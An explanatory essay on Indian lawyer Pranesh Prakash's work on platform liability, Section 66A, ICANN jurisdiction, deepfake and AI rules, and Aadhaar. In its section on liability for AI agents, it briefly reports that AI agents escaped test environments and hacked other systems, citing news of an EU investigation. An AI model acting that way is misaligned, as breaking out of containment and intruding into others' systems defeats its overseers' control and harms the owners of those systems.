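# Pranesh Prakash on AI regulation, free speech and India's technology governance

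## Prakash's career and the Indian law he writes about

Pranesh Prakash is an Indian lawyer and policy researcher who works on internet law, including online speech, platform liability, privacy, copyright, and the institutions that run the network. He co-founded the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit in Bangalore that has researched internet policy since 2008, and was a policy director there until 2018. Most of his work concerns questions older than AI regulation, such as who may order a website to delete a post and which country's courts have jurisdiction over the internet's address system. His two main pieces on AI, a 2018 essay on its dangers and a 2026 article on copyright, both appeared in the newspaper The Hindu.

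According to *About me*, the biography on his website, Prakash took a degree in arts and law at the National Law School in Bangalore and helped found the Indian Journal of Law and Technology as a student. He is an affiliated fellow of the Information Society Project at Yale Law School. In 2019 he held a fellowship at New America, an American think tank, where he studied why India's parliament does not record its votes and whether open technical standards would improve parliamentary and court records. New America's profile, *Pranesh Prakash*, places him in the "founding team" of CIS and lists him as a fellow there, so he remained connected to the Centre after giving up the directorship. It also lists him as legal lead of Creative Commons India, part of the movement behind licences that let authors share their work freely.

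Prakash is now principal consultant at Anekaanta, a law and policy advisory, and a policy fellow at LIRNEasia, an Asian think tank. LIRNEasia's *Can Copyright Law still serve the public interest* (2026) describes him as co-principal investigator of its D4D Asia research project. According to his 2026 byline in The Hindu, he also works with technology companies. Such companies have money at stake in platform liability and AI training data, which readers may want to consider when weighing his arguments on either.

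### How Indian law reaches a single post

India's main statute on online activity is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). Parliament passed the Act and can amend it, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) writes rules under it. Intermediaries are services that store or carry other people's content, such as social networks, hosts and internet providers. They must follow MeitY's rules or risk losing a protection known as safe harbour.

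Safe harbour comes from Section 79 of the Act, whose text appears in UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*. An intermediary is generally not liable for information that a third party has posted. To qualify, the service must either only provide access to a communication system, or refrain from initiating a transmission, choosing its recipients, or selecting or changing its contents. It must also observe "due diligence" and follow the central government's prescribed guidelines. It loses the protection if it helped to commit the unlawful act, or if it learns, or a government agency notifies it, that someone is using the material to break the law and it fails to remove the material "expeditiously".

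The phrase about government guidelines matters because it lets ministers add conditions that Parliament never wrote into the Act. The ministry then responsible relied on it for the first set of IT Rules, *The Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011* (2011). MeitY replaced those rules in 2021 and has kept amending the new ones. One set of changes took effect on 15 November 2025, another followed in early 2026, and the ministry circulated a further draft on 30 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *From safe harbour to command-and-control* (2026), that draft would make "executive direction itself" the standard of compliance. Rules go before Parliament but need no vote to take effect, so a government can change what a platform must do to stay protected much faster than it can change the Act.

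Safe harbour covers both civil and criminal liability, as the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Indias Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* (2026) explains. A platform that loses this protection is liable only if someone shows that a post broke a law, such as defamation law, and that the platform shares the blame. But the platform has to defend that case on the merits instead of relying on Section 79.

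This can lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Suppose a resident of a new block of flats posts that the builder used substandard cement, and the builder complains to the platform that the post is defamatory. The platform has no way to inspect the cement. If the post earns ten rupees in advertising and losing a lawsuit would cost a million, keeping the post is worthwhile only if the chance of losing is below one in 100,000. Deleting it forfeits the ten rupees and may annoy a user, but Section 79 does not penalise the platform for removing a post that turns out to be true. The platform therefore deletes the post, even if its staff think the resident is very probably right.

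The Supreme Court weakened this incentive in 2015 in Shreya Singhal v Union of India, where it also struck down Section 66A, which made it an offence to send offensive messages. The judges held that an intermediary has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material only when it receives a court order or a government notification. The builder's letter alone therefore no longer puts safe harbour at risk. But a builder with friends in a government department can still get a notification sent, and the platform then has the same incentive to remove the material, along with a deadline. The Internet Democracy Project's *Section 79 and the IT Rules* calls the system set up by the IT Rules a "privatisation of censorship", since a company makes a decision that would otherwise belong to a judge.

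Platforms used to have a weak reason to leave posts up, because choosing among posts might look like "selecting" content, which Section 79 forbids to some intermediaries that want protection. The 2026 amendment removed that worry for AI-generated material. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* reports that taking such material down in compliance with the rules does not breach the safe harbour conditions.

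Article 19(1)(a) of the constitution gives every citizen freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) allows the state to impose "reasonable restrictions" by law, but only on the grounds it lists. These are defamation, contempt of court, incitement to an offence, public order, decency or morality, good relations with other countries, and India's security, sovereignty and integrity. The list doesn't include falsehood or giving offence. In Shreya Singhal, the court limited takedown orders to the same grounds, so defamation is the only one that could support a notification about the cement post. But courts apply these limits only when somebody brings a case. If a platform quietly deletes the post as a precaution, the resident has no order to challenge, and few people will sue over one post.

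### Who controls the internet's address book

Prakash's work on internet governance concerns pressure on a different set of middlemen, the organisations that keep domain names working. The central one is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in California in 1998. ICANN coordinates domain names, the numerical addresses of machines, and the technical parameters that let networks communicate. It makes policy through what it calls a multistakeholder model, in which governments, companies, engineers, civil society groups and individual users try to reach consensus. In a treaty body such as a United Nations agency, by contrast, states make the decisions.

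Prakash has worked within the multistakeholder model but has not supported it uncritically. A conference biography, re:publica's *Pranesh Prakash*, lists him on the executive committee of ICANN's Non-Commercial Users Constituency. When India proposed a United Nations committee on internet policy, many civil society groups and technology companies called it a UN takeover. Prakash (2012), in *The web of our strife*, gave it conditional support. He argued that governments were already regulating the internet individually, often with effects far beyond their borders, and that a common body might restrain them. Before the committee went ahead, he wanted limits on its powers and some assurance that governments would heed the outside groups advising it. He also drew on a point by two libertarian scholars, Milton Mueller and Adam Thierer, that multistakeholderism is only a process. It determines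 who takes part in decisions, but not when a government may block a website.

Prakash also doubted that ICANN was as open as it claimed. In *CIS Statement at ICANN 49's Public Forum* (2014), he pointed out that 624 of the 1,010 registrars, the companies that ICANN accredits to sell domain names, were American, and that seven came from the 54 countries of Africa. The following year he and a colleague, Jyoti Panday, examined who had shaped the plan for ending American supervision of the address system. In *Response by CIS to the draft proposal* (2015), they found 239 people on the main mailing lists, of whom 98 had sent twenty messages or more. Among those 98 people, 39 were from the United States (two in five, although the submission prints "1 in 4"), 76 came from industry or the technical community, and four spoke mainly for governments. Prakash and Panday admitted that the twenty-message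 cut-off was arbitrary, but the imbalance is large enough that a different one would probably not remove it. Counting emails is also a rough way to measure influence.

The US exercised this supervision through the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .in. ICANN processed requests to change the list, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, approved them. Verisign, the American company that runs .com, then edited the list. In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it would hand over its role to the "global multistakeholder community".

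Prakash thought this changed much less than it appeared to. In *Jurisdiction* (2016), an article for the website openDemocracy, he listed eleven areas in which it matters whose law applies to ICANN, including sanctions, antitrust, data protection, trademarks and disputes over new domains. Some depend on where an office is (Turkish labour law covers ICANN's staff in Istanbul) and others on what ICANN writes into its contracts. Sanctions depend on where ICANN is incorporated. Because it is a Californian corporation, it has to consider whether American law lets it comply when a country under American sanctions asks for a change to its entry in the root zone.

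The transition did not change that place of incorporation. ICANN's new by-laws required the body that would run the root zone functions to be a Californian non-profit, and this requirement was among the hardest clauses to amend. Prakash concluded that American power had become more entrenched. He also reported that Larry Strickling, the head of the NTIA, said no when Prakash asked him whether Congress would accept a move abroad, given that the system's technical stability did not depend on an American address.

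Most of his evidence that the danger was real came from .com addresses. Verisign, which runs .com, is an American company, so a US court can order it to redirect any .com address, even one whose owner, seller and host are all abroad. Prakash and Panday cited more than 700 such seizures, including that of the Spanish site Rojadirecta, which Spanish courts had found legal.

He proposed "jurisdictional resilience" as a remedy. Engineers spread root servers around the world so that one failure cannot bring down the system, and he wanted the same precaution against legal failure. Technical operators would have limited immunity from the orders of the state where they are based, and they would be divided among several countries. The body that makes policy and the body that carries it out would be subject to different legal systems, so Verisign's job of editing the root zone might pass to an organisation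 in Sweden or Japan. He added that he did not think the United States was a worse host than any other country.

Defenders of keeping ICANN in California were answering other critics and did not name Prakash, but their arguments directly address his. Philip Corwin, a lawyer for domain-name businesses, argued in *The Irritating Irresolution of ICANN Jurisdiction* (2016) that the United States is an unusually safe home because the First Amendment bars its government from forcing ICANN to use the root zone for censorship. He read the by-laws in the opposite way to Prakash, complaining that they failed to lock ICANN's own headquarters into California. The argument made by Becky Burr, an ICANN board member writing in a personal capacity, is probably harder to answer. The 2016 reforms gave ICANN's community powers to discipline the board, and Californian non-profit law makes those powers enforceable.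 In *Blog post on ICANN's jurisdiction* (2017), Burr warned that they would likely become unenforceable if ICANN moved beyond the reach of that law. In the same exchange, the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig denied that moving would achieve much, since ICANN is subject to the law of every country in which it does business.

Rosenzweig's objection applies only partly to Prakash's proposal. Prakash asked for immunity for technical operators and expressly not for policymaking venues, so the community could in principle still sue ICANN's board in California, while an order to delete a country's domain would have no effect. The objection weakens Prakash's evidence more, since the .com seizures happened because Verisign is American and would have happened even if ICANN had been in Geneva. To prevent them, the immunity would have to cover Verisign's commercial business of running .com, and Prakash did not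 say whether it should. He named a host-country agreement, a statute, a UN resolution and a treaty as possible legal instruments, and wrote that CIS was still investigating which would be best.

That gap mattered when an ICANN working group took up jurisdiction after the transition. According to the Internet Governance Project, an academic group that took part, nobody brought the working group a specific draft of an immunity agreement. The only concrete idea was to use an American statute on international organisations, which would have required permission from Congress. Mueller, whom Prakash had quoted in support of his case on American influence, thought that would "backfire" with a Republican Congress. Late in 2017, at Brazil's insistence, the group left immunity for further discussion. It did recommend that ICANN seek a general licence from the US Treasury so that sanctions would stop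 interfering with domain names in the countries they target. That dealt with the first item on Prakash's list of eleven without moving anything out of California.

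## Free speech, platform liability and deepfake rules

Prakash's main dispute with the Indian government has been over who may order an intermediary to remove a post. In 2011 he argued that the order should come from a court, or from officials who follow a procedure with safeguards. The Supreme Court adopted part of that proposal in 2015, and the part it left out was still causing litigation ten years later.

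### The 2011 IT Rules

The Department of Information Technology, MeitY's predecessor, published draft intermediary due diligence rules on 7 February 2011 and took comments until 25 February. On the last day, Prakash (2011) posted *CIS Para-wise Comments on Intermediary Due Diligence Rules, 2011*, a joint submission in which CIS and Privacy India recommended deleting most of the clauses they discussed.

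Its main legal objection was that the department had exceeded its powers. Parliament had let the government define the "due diligence" an intermediary must show to keep safe harbour, but many of the clauses had little to do with diligence. One required intermediaries to warn users that they could lose their accounts for breaking the terms of service, so an internet provider that forgot the warning could have become liable for a customer's defamatory post. Another clause obliged intermediaries to give user information to government agencies on written request, although rules under another section of the IT Act already required agencies to get permission from a "competent authority" first.

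Draft Rule 3(2) made every intermediary tell its users not to post anything on a long list, which included material that was "blasphemous" or "disparaging" or that caused "annoyance". Draft Rule 3(4) required the intermediary to act against such material once an official authority complained in writing, so an authority could silence its critics by sending a signed email. The submission argued that this violated the constitution and bypassed Section 69A of the Act, which lets the government block online material on a short list of grounds and after a set procedure. Officials would have little reason to follow that procedure if a written complaint achieved the same result.

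The submission proposed reducing Rule 3(2) to a single item, a ban on breaking the law. Intermediaries would have to remove material only if a court ordered it or a direction followed the Section 69A procedure. The submission also objected to imposing the same terms on every service, since the law does not treat a post office like a newspaper.

The final rules, issued on 11 April, moved further from this proposal. Any "affected person" could now complain, and the intermediary had 36 hours to act. When the press criticised the rules, the department replied that large internet companies already used such terms and that no industry association had objected to the wording. It also said that only a court could settle disputes over the terms' meaning, and that the government had no power to intervene.

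In *Rebuttal of DIT's Misleading Statements on New Internet Rules*, Prakash (2011) answered that a company enforcing its own terms may investigate a complaint before acting, whereas the rules made removal compulsory. The department was right that a user could go to court, but by then the post would be gone. Prakash wanted the person complaining to have to prove the case first. He called the claim about consultation "a blatant lie" and produced an email receipt showing that the account of the department's head of cyber law had opened comments from the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) on 3 March. CIS's comparative grid, *Response to the DIT regarding the Due Diligence of Intermediaries*, includes columns for the Confederation of Indian Industry and Yahoo!, so industry had taken part, though it may not have objected to the wording then in dispute.

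### Dara's takedown test

Later that year Rishabh Dara, a researcher hosted by CIS, tested whether intermediaries would remove lawful posts in response to flawed takedown notices. He sent notices to seven prominent services, including search engines and news sites. Six removed the material he had complained about, and several removed much more (Dara, 2011, *Intermediary Liability in India*).

One search engine received a notice about three gambling websites. It replied after 120 hours that the rules did not apply to search engines, then removed the sites anyway, along with more than 2,000 indexed pages from each. A news site received a complaint about one reader's comment on the campaign for a separate state of Telangana, and deleted all 15 comments under the article. Another news site deleted eight of the 22 comments under a story on legalising gambling, although Dara had complained about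 only one. It defended a news article of its own on gambling, which he had also targeted, as a contribution to a public debate. (The takedown rules do not cover a site's own articles, and Dara wanted to see whether the site knew that. He later conceded that the test was a poor one, since even a site that knew might prefer not to argue the point.)

The only company that refused to comply had received the least plausible notice. Dara argued that its listing for diapers could "harm minors" because any diaper causes a rash if a child wears it wet for long enough. The company's lawyers called the notice frivolous and threatened to sue.

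The test has several weaknesses. It covered only seven intermediaries, and Dara did not disclose how he chose them, in order to protect their identities. One of the six rejected his notice, and the links may have disappeared only because another company in the sample ran its search engine. Two of the three gambling sites did offer online gambling, so removing at least some of their pages was arguably correct. The third only published papers on the mathematics of betting. Without a comparison group, the test cannot show how many of these comments a cautious news editor would have deleted before the rules existed. Dara also did the work on a fellowship from Google, an intermediary with a stake in the answer. Still, the results are good evidence that a defective complaint often worked in 2011, but much weaker evidence about how far the rules were to blame.

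Dara's remedy differed from the one in the CIS submission. He wanted the intermediary to forward each complaint to the person who posted the material. If that person was willing to defend it in court, the post would stay up and the complainant could sue. This would spare people the cost of going to court over posts that nobody wants to defend, but a user with little money might give up a lawful post.

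### Section 66A

While the IT Rules put pressure on intermediaries, Section 66A of the IT Act made senders liable to up to three years in prison and a fine. Clause (a) covered any message that was "grossly offensive" or had "menacing character". Clause (b) covered information that the sender knew to be false and sent persistently to cause "annoyance, inconvenience, danger, obstruction, insult, injury, criminal intimidation, enmity, hatred, or ill will". Clause (c) covered email meant to annoy or inconvenience people, or to mislead them about its origin.

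Prakash had called the section unconstitutional in February 2009, before it came into force. He returned to it in November 2012, after police used it over Facebook comments about the late politician Bal Thackeray. Prakash (2012), in *Breaking Down Section 66A of the IT Act*, took each clause in turn:

- Clause (a) did not specify who had to find a message grossly offensive, the recipient or a reasonable person. A similar phrase in India's post office law applied only to messages from one person to another, while Section 66A could reach anything on the internet.
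- Clause (b) set the same penalty for calling someone a moron as for threatening to kill them. The penal code already covered threats and hoax bomb warnings, and he saw no constitutional basis for jailing people over insults, even false and persistent ones.
- Legislators had added clause (c) to deal with spam, but it did not require a message to be unsolicited or sent in bulk. Its definition of email was so wide that it took in almost any electronic communication.

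He traced much of the wording to a 1935 British law on telephone calls, which carried a maximum penalty of one month in prison. He calculated that if India had increased the penalty for criminal defamation at the same rate, it would be 72 years. Copying from Britain was also risky because British courts generally cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a law that survives there would not necessarily be valid in India.

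The lawyer J. Sai Deepak had read "sends" more narrowly, as covering only messages directed at a particular person and not public posts. Prakash thought this would be a sensible amendment but an inaccurate reading of the existing text. He pointed out that a blogger also "sends" a post to a server, and that British courts had applied similar wording to Twitter.

In *Draft nonsense*, a newspaper article published the same week, Prakash (2012) also argued that Section 66A was unnecessary. Police had used it over a cartoon of the politician Mamata Banerjee and over online threats of sexual assault, and in all but one of the five cases he listed they had added a charge under another law. This suggests that Section 66A overlapped considerably with other laws, although the added charges would not necessarily have led to convictions. Police could make arrests under the section without a warrant,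 which in his view made it a favourite tool for harassing people into silence.

### What the Supreme Court accepted

In Shreya Singhal, decided on 24 March 2015, the Supreme Court agreed with Prakash about Section 66A but went further than some of his suggestions. It struck down the whole section as vague, disproportionate and likely to have a "chilling effect" on lawful speech. Prakash had thought part of clause (c) worth keeping against spam and phishing, and had suggested limiting the section to messages aimed at a particular person. He celebrated the ruling in a Twitter post that Global Voices reproduced, and asked, "Will they do the same for s79(3)?"

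The Supreme Court kept Section 79(3)(b), the clause on notices of unlawful material, but narrowed it so that a letter from an offended individual no longer counted. That gave Prakash half of what CIS had asked for in 2011. CIS had also wanted government demands to go through the Section 69A procedure, which the court did not require. Deepak (2015), in *India intermediary liability regime a historic opportunity missed by the Supreme Court*, objected that this left the executive deciding what was lawful.

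Prakash was more positive in a Times of India article that week, *Three reasons why 66A verdict is momentous* (2015). He thought the ruling would reduce "invisible censorship" by private companies, but noted that the IT Rules still contained phrases such as "grossly offensive", which the court had just found too vague in Section 66A. He also suggested that India's constitution, with its fixed list of permitted restrictions, might in some cases protect speech at least as well as the American First Amendment, if judges read the list properly.

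On website blocking, the court upheld Section 69A because its rules include safeguards such as a hearing for the website's owner and written reasons. The 2011 submission had presented those safeguards as the proper route, but Prakash complained that courts did not follow them when ordering blocks. A Delhi court had blocked a blog post about website blocking by the legal academic Na Vijayashankar without telling him. Vijayashankar found out only when Prakash published a list of blocked sites that he had obtained through a freedom of information request. This is a problem for Prakash's own remedy, since a court order protects a speaker much less if the judge never hears from them.

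### The 2021 rules and the X case

The 2021 IT Rules added duties for social networks with at least five million registered users in India. The Internet Society (2021), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, considers that a low threshold in a country of 1.3 billion people. The duties included automated filtering, voluntary identity checks for users and tight deadlines for removing content. Messaging services also had to be able to identify the first sender of a message. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), the government argued that encrypted services make work harder for police and security agencies. Critics replied that a service that cannot read its users' messages could trace one only by weakening the encryption or keeping records on everybody.

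CIS had responded to a 2018 draft of these changes in *Response to the draft of the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines (Amendment) Rules)*, which Grover, Hickok and colleagues wrote "with inputs from" Prakash. He was not an author, so the paper's arguments cannot be treated as his.

The gap the Supreme Court had left in 2015 led to a lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter. The government was sending takedown orders under Section 79(3)(b) and the 2021 rules, and had built an online portal, Sahyog, to issue them. In *X Corp v. Union of India*, the company asked the Karnataka High Court to declare that blocking orders could be issued only under Section 69A, which was close to what CIS had proposed in 2011. The court dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025 (Gupta 2025, *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech in India*). Officials could therefore keep demanding removals without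 the hearing that had helped persuade the Supreme Court to uphold Section 69A.

### Permission for AI models

The government first tried to regulate generative AI through the same rules. In November 2023 it asked large social networks to remove deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint by the person affected, and issued another advisory that December. The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, later called an answer that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to the question "Is Modi a fascist?" a direct violation of the intermediary rules. Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* links that answer to the advisory that MeitY issued on 1 March 2024.

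The March advisory told intermediaries and platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. They also had to warn users that the models could be wrong, and to label synthetic media or embed identifying metadata in it. The government's stated concerns included bias and threats to elections. *Why has the government issued an AI advisory* (Deep, 2024), an explainer in The Hindu, reports that some in the industry thought the permission requirement would hinder innovation.

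AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) reports that MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, dropping the permission requirement but keeping most of the rest. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) took the reversal as a sign of agile policymaking, which is a generous reading. The ministry could withdraw the requirement in two weeks because it had imposed it without any formal process, and it could have brought it back just as quickly. Advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out, and this limited the damage.

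### Labels and three-hour takedowns

MeitY issued binding rules on synthetically generated information on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* lists the main duties: platforms must label realistic AI-made material, attach information about its provenance, help detect and block unlawful material, and remove flagged unlawful content within three hours. An October 2025 draft required a label covering at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip, but the final rules require a "prominent" label instead. Prakash does not appear to have commented publicly on the final rules.

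The government has a serious case for the rules. It cited misinformation, impersonation and election interference when it published the draft, and Outlook Business' *Govt tightens grip on deepfakes, drafts rules for AI transparency* (2025) gives the example of a deepfake video of the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman. Kashyap (2025), in *The Digital Mirage*, argues that deepfakes strain India's existing laws and threaten people's dignity as well as elections. A fake sexual image or fraudulent investment video does much of its harm in the first few hours, so a remedy that takes a week is nearly useless. China and the United States have also acted, and King Stubb & Kasiva's *India's New IT Rules on Synthetic Media* compares India's rules with China's mandatory labels and the American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent.

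But the shorter deadlines apply to all content, including posts made without AI, as LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026) explains. Limits of 24 to 36 hours became limits of two to three hours. Concern about deepfakes therefore justifies only part of the change. Once an official sends a notification, a platform has the same three hours to act on a political post in a person's own words, which leaves almost no time to question the order or contact the author. In Dara's test, even 36 hours was too short for one news site that was trying to comply.

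A fraudster who runs a freely available model on a private computer can leave out a required label, so the people most likely to comply with a labelling rule are those who had no intention of deceiving anyone. The rule may still help if viewers come to expect labels and platforms get good at spotting unlabelled fakes.

### Draft amendments and safe harbour for AI companies

The draft amendments of 30 March 2026 could give the ministry's less formal instructions more force. According to the Mondaq analysis, the draft would make executive direction the standard of compliance. If so, a platform that ignored an instruction like the March 2024 advisory would risk losing its safe harbour, and MeitY could bring back a permission requirement for AI models without writing a new rule. In 2011, CIS objected that the department was using "due diligence" to create duties Parliament had not authorised.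 That objection would apply even more strongly here than to the rules CIS was criticising then.

It is also unsettled whether companies such as Google and OpenAI have safe harbour for what their chatbots write. Section 79 protects an intermediary from liability for "third party information". The user supplies the question, but the company's model composes the answer, which looks more like publishing than carrying somebody else's post. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *MeitY advisory* noted in 2024 that it was unclear how platforms that are not intermediaries could be liable for breaking the IT Rules.

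Dara argued in his study that the law should assess each of a company's services separately. On that view, Google could be an intermediary when it hosts a YouTube video and a publisher when Gemini answers a question. Chandrasekhar would then have been wrong to accuse Google of breaking the intermediary rules over Gemini's answer about Modi, but this would help Google little, because it would have no safe harbour and would be responsible for Gemini's words as a newspaper is for its own articles.

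## AI risk, AI regulation and personal data

In March 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Prakash wrote his only general essay on the dangers of AI. The essay is about 600 words long and mostly discusses how governments should prepare to regulate AI, with little on what the rules should contain.

### The 2018 essay

In *Is AI a danger to humanity?*, Prakash (2018) distinguished strong AI, or "thinking" machines, from weak AI, which is built for particular tasks such as translating text or recognising faces. He thought strong AI was still far off. Weak AI was already everywhere because computers had become fast enough to run mathematical techniques researchers had been developing since the 1940s. Weak AI also needs a lot of data. A chess program can produce its own by playing millions of games against itself, but other systems learn from data people supply and pick up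 any errors or bias in it.

Prakash thought AI was useful. Google's automatic captions helped deaf people follow YouTube videos, though only in some languages, and image recognition could describe a scene aloud to blind people. He mentioned, but neither endorsed nor answered, warnings from Stephen Hawking, Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk about AI and a coming "technological singularity", roughly the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control.

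Prakash worried about the speed of change from AI, which he saw as its greatest promise when the change was beneficial and its greatest danger when it was harmful. Ethical norms and regulation had not kept up, and he thought they were unlikely to. He therefore wanted AI companies to employ ethicists as well as mathematicians, and regulators to work with academics and citizens' groups. The second proposal matters more, because an ethicist employed by a company can advise against a product but usually can't stop it.

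Prakash named three instruments for regulators: laws on the data that AI learns from, more power for citizens and consumers against the companies and governments that use AI, and bans on some uses, which he did not specify. He wanted immediate discussion of harms ranging from joblessness to discrimination by automated decisions. He thought liability for an AI's independent decisions could perhaps wait, because strong AI was distant. He said governments needed "clear theories of harms and trade-offs" before regulating, and he urged researchers to help supply them through public debate.

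### Liability for AI agents

Postponing liability was probably the essay's weakest step. Liability becomes difficult whenever a machine acts without a person approving each decision, which it can do without "thinking" in any deep sense. The philosopher Sundar Sarukkai made a similar point in a companion piece in The Hindu, *Purely intelligent creatures, whether people or machines, are bad for humanity*. He saw AI's degree of independence as the fundamental difference between it and a knife, or even a more complex machine.

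By December 2026, who should pay for an AI agent's mistakes was a practical question. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. These agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). If an agent given a vague instruction buys a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, either the user or the company that built the agent has to bear the cost.

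A more serious case surfaced the same week, when Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, said that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. A court may find that no person ordered such a break-in.

Prakash wrote only that these questions might not need answers "as of now", and in 2018 it was reasonable to focus limited attention on discrimination first. He does not appear to have published anything since on extinction risk, safety testing of the most capable ("frontier") models, or a pause in AI development.

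### Acting before harm is proven

If regulation already lags behind technology, waiting for researchers to agree on clear theories before regulating will make it lag further. The delay matters most when the damage is hard to reverse. An employer who discovers that a hiring model rejects women can stop using it and reconsider the applications, but nobody can recall a stolen medical database once copies are circulating.

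Prakash's condition still allows a government to regulate before anybody has been injured, because a theory of harm explains how a practice would injure people. Competition regulators block mergers on this basis before prices rise. A government could likewise require secure testing of AI agents on the theory that an agent able to find security flaws might exploit them outside the test. Asking for the trade-offs as well would have helped with MeitY's short-lived 2024 permission requirement for AI models.

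There is also a good argument for starting with jobs and discrimination. These harms fall on identifiable people who can complain, and governments have long experience with unemployment support and anti-discrimination law. *India's AI Reckoning* (Jain and Tiwari, 2026) calls for comprehensive AI legislation that focuses on labour market protections and geopolitical resilience as well as innovation.

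International politics moved in this direction for a while. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026) describes the 2025 Paris AI summit, which India co-chaired, as a shift from "speculative catastrophic risks" to a wider agenda that included the future of work. Now that AI agents have escaped and hacked other systems, "speculative" is a poor description of loss of control, although such hacking is still far from human extinction. A government setting priorities in late 2026 would have less reason than Prakash had to postpone dealing with AI's independent behaviour.

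### India's AI governance guidelines

MeitY announced the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. The drafting committee it had appointed named six categories of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. Prakash was also concerned about discrimination. The committee did not include job losses from automation in its list, and it expected wide adoption of AI to create jobs.

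MeitY's committee decided that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, because existing laws could address many of the risks. It wanted a risk assessment framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", and a national database to which companies could report AI incidents without the threat of penalties. Requiring evidence of harm is a stricter test than Prakash's, since such evidence usually means that somebody has already been harmed. But the committee did not apply this test to everything. It recommended requiring human oversight in sensitive sectors and suggested automatic circuit breakers for systems that act too fast for a person to intervene, such as high-speed trading algorithms, and neither measure depended on an accident happening in India first.

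The committee proposed a graded liability system based on a company's function, the level of risk and how much care the company had taken. It also thought that safe harbour would not apply to many AI systems that generate or modify content, and it wanted Parliament to amend the IT Act to settle the matter. A graded system helps a court decide how much blame a company deserves, but a hospital may still have to absorb the loss if an AI agent breaks into its computers despite the developer's reasonable precautions.

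The guidelines only partly match Prakash's three instruments. For data law, the committee relied on India's 2023 data protection act. It left open whether companies may train models on publicly available personal data, and whether modern AI can work under a rule that companies use data only for the purpose for which they collected it.

To give individuals more power, the committee wanted companies to offer accessible complaint procedures and suggested a right for people to move their data between services. These measures would mostly help people against companies, but Prakash had also named governments. The committee's recommendations on regulation and risk mitigation include no new bans. The closest is a proposal to review India's law against prenatal sex selection, because an AI model that reads scans could be misused to learn the sex of a foetus.

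The committee also favoured what it called a "techno-legal" approach, which means building legal requirements into software. A system might, for example, refuse to share a person's data without a digital token recording that person's consent. Aneja (2026), in *Aligning AI with the Public Interest*, argues that this approach falls "noticeably short". The committee itself accepted that the consent system it had in mind for AI training could do little about a model's effects after training.

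The government has since moved towards legislation. In July 2026, S. Krishnan, the senior MeitY official who signed the foreword to the guidelines, said that India might need a dedicated AI law (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month and called safety its most important point (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

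### Aadhaar

Prakash wrote about personal data before he wrote about AI. He mainly criticised Aadhaar, India's national identity number, which the government links to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. The committee behind the AI guidelines cited Aadhaar as an example of infrastructure with "built-in privacy". Prakash had argued nearly the opposite in *Aadhaar marks a fundamental shift in citizen-state relations* (2017), an article for the Hindustan Times.

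Prakash opened with an advertisement by OnGrid, a company that sells background checks. In it, a phone camera points at a crowd and an app displays each person's date of birth, address and partly hidden name and Aadhaar number. OnGrid noted on its website that its customers must obtain the person's consent. Prakash pointed out that only the law, not the technology, required this.

Prakash considered the Aadhaar Act weak. Every time a person used Aadhaar to prove their identity, they left a record with the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the system, so the government might be able to learn what medicines they bought. The Act did not stop a drug manufacturer from buying records from several pharmacies and using the Aadhaar numbers in them to build profiles of customers. A citizen whose data had leaked could not bring a case under the Act, though UIDAI could. In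 March 2016 the upper house of parliament voted to let people leave the system if they had other identification, but the lower house rejected the amendment.

Prakash also thought that UIDAI had abandoned its original design. A confidential 2009 document published by WikiLeaks described a system that would answer only yes or no to questions such as whether a fingerprint matched a number. In 2012 UIDAI added a service that sends a person's details to the organisation making the request. The 2009 document also included a commitment to prevent profiling, which was missing from a 2014 description of the system.

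Prakash's security argument concerned Aadhaar Pay, a service due to start that month, which would let shoppers pay with an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint. The fingerprint would work as a password, but people leave fingerprints wherever they go, and German hackers had already fooled an iPhone's sensor with a print copied from a photograph of a glass. A stolen fingerprint also can't be replaced the way a bank card can. Prakash wanted the government to stop relying on biometrics alone to approve transactions, and to remove the central biometric database.

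These examples show that an attack was possible, but Prakash cited no case of a thief using a copied print to empty an Aadhaar-linked account. Lifting prints from glasses is also slow. A leak from the central database would give criminals millions of prints at once, so removing the database would eliminate the larger danger. But UIDAI uses it to check whether a new applicant has already enrolled, and Prakash did not explain how UIDAI could catch duplicates without it. He did complain that UIDAI had published nothing since 2012 on how well the check worked.

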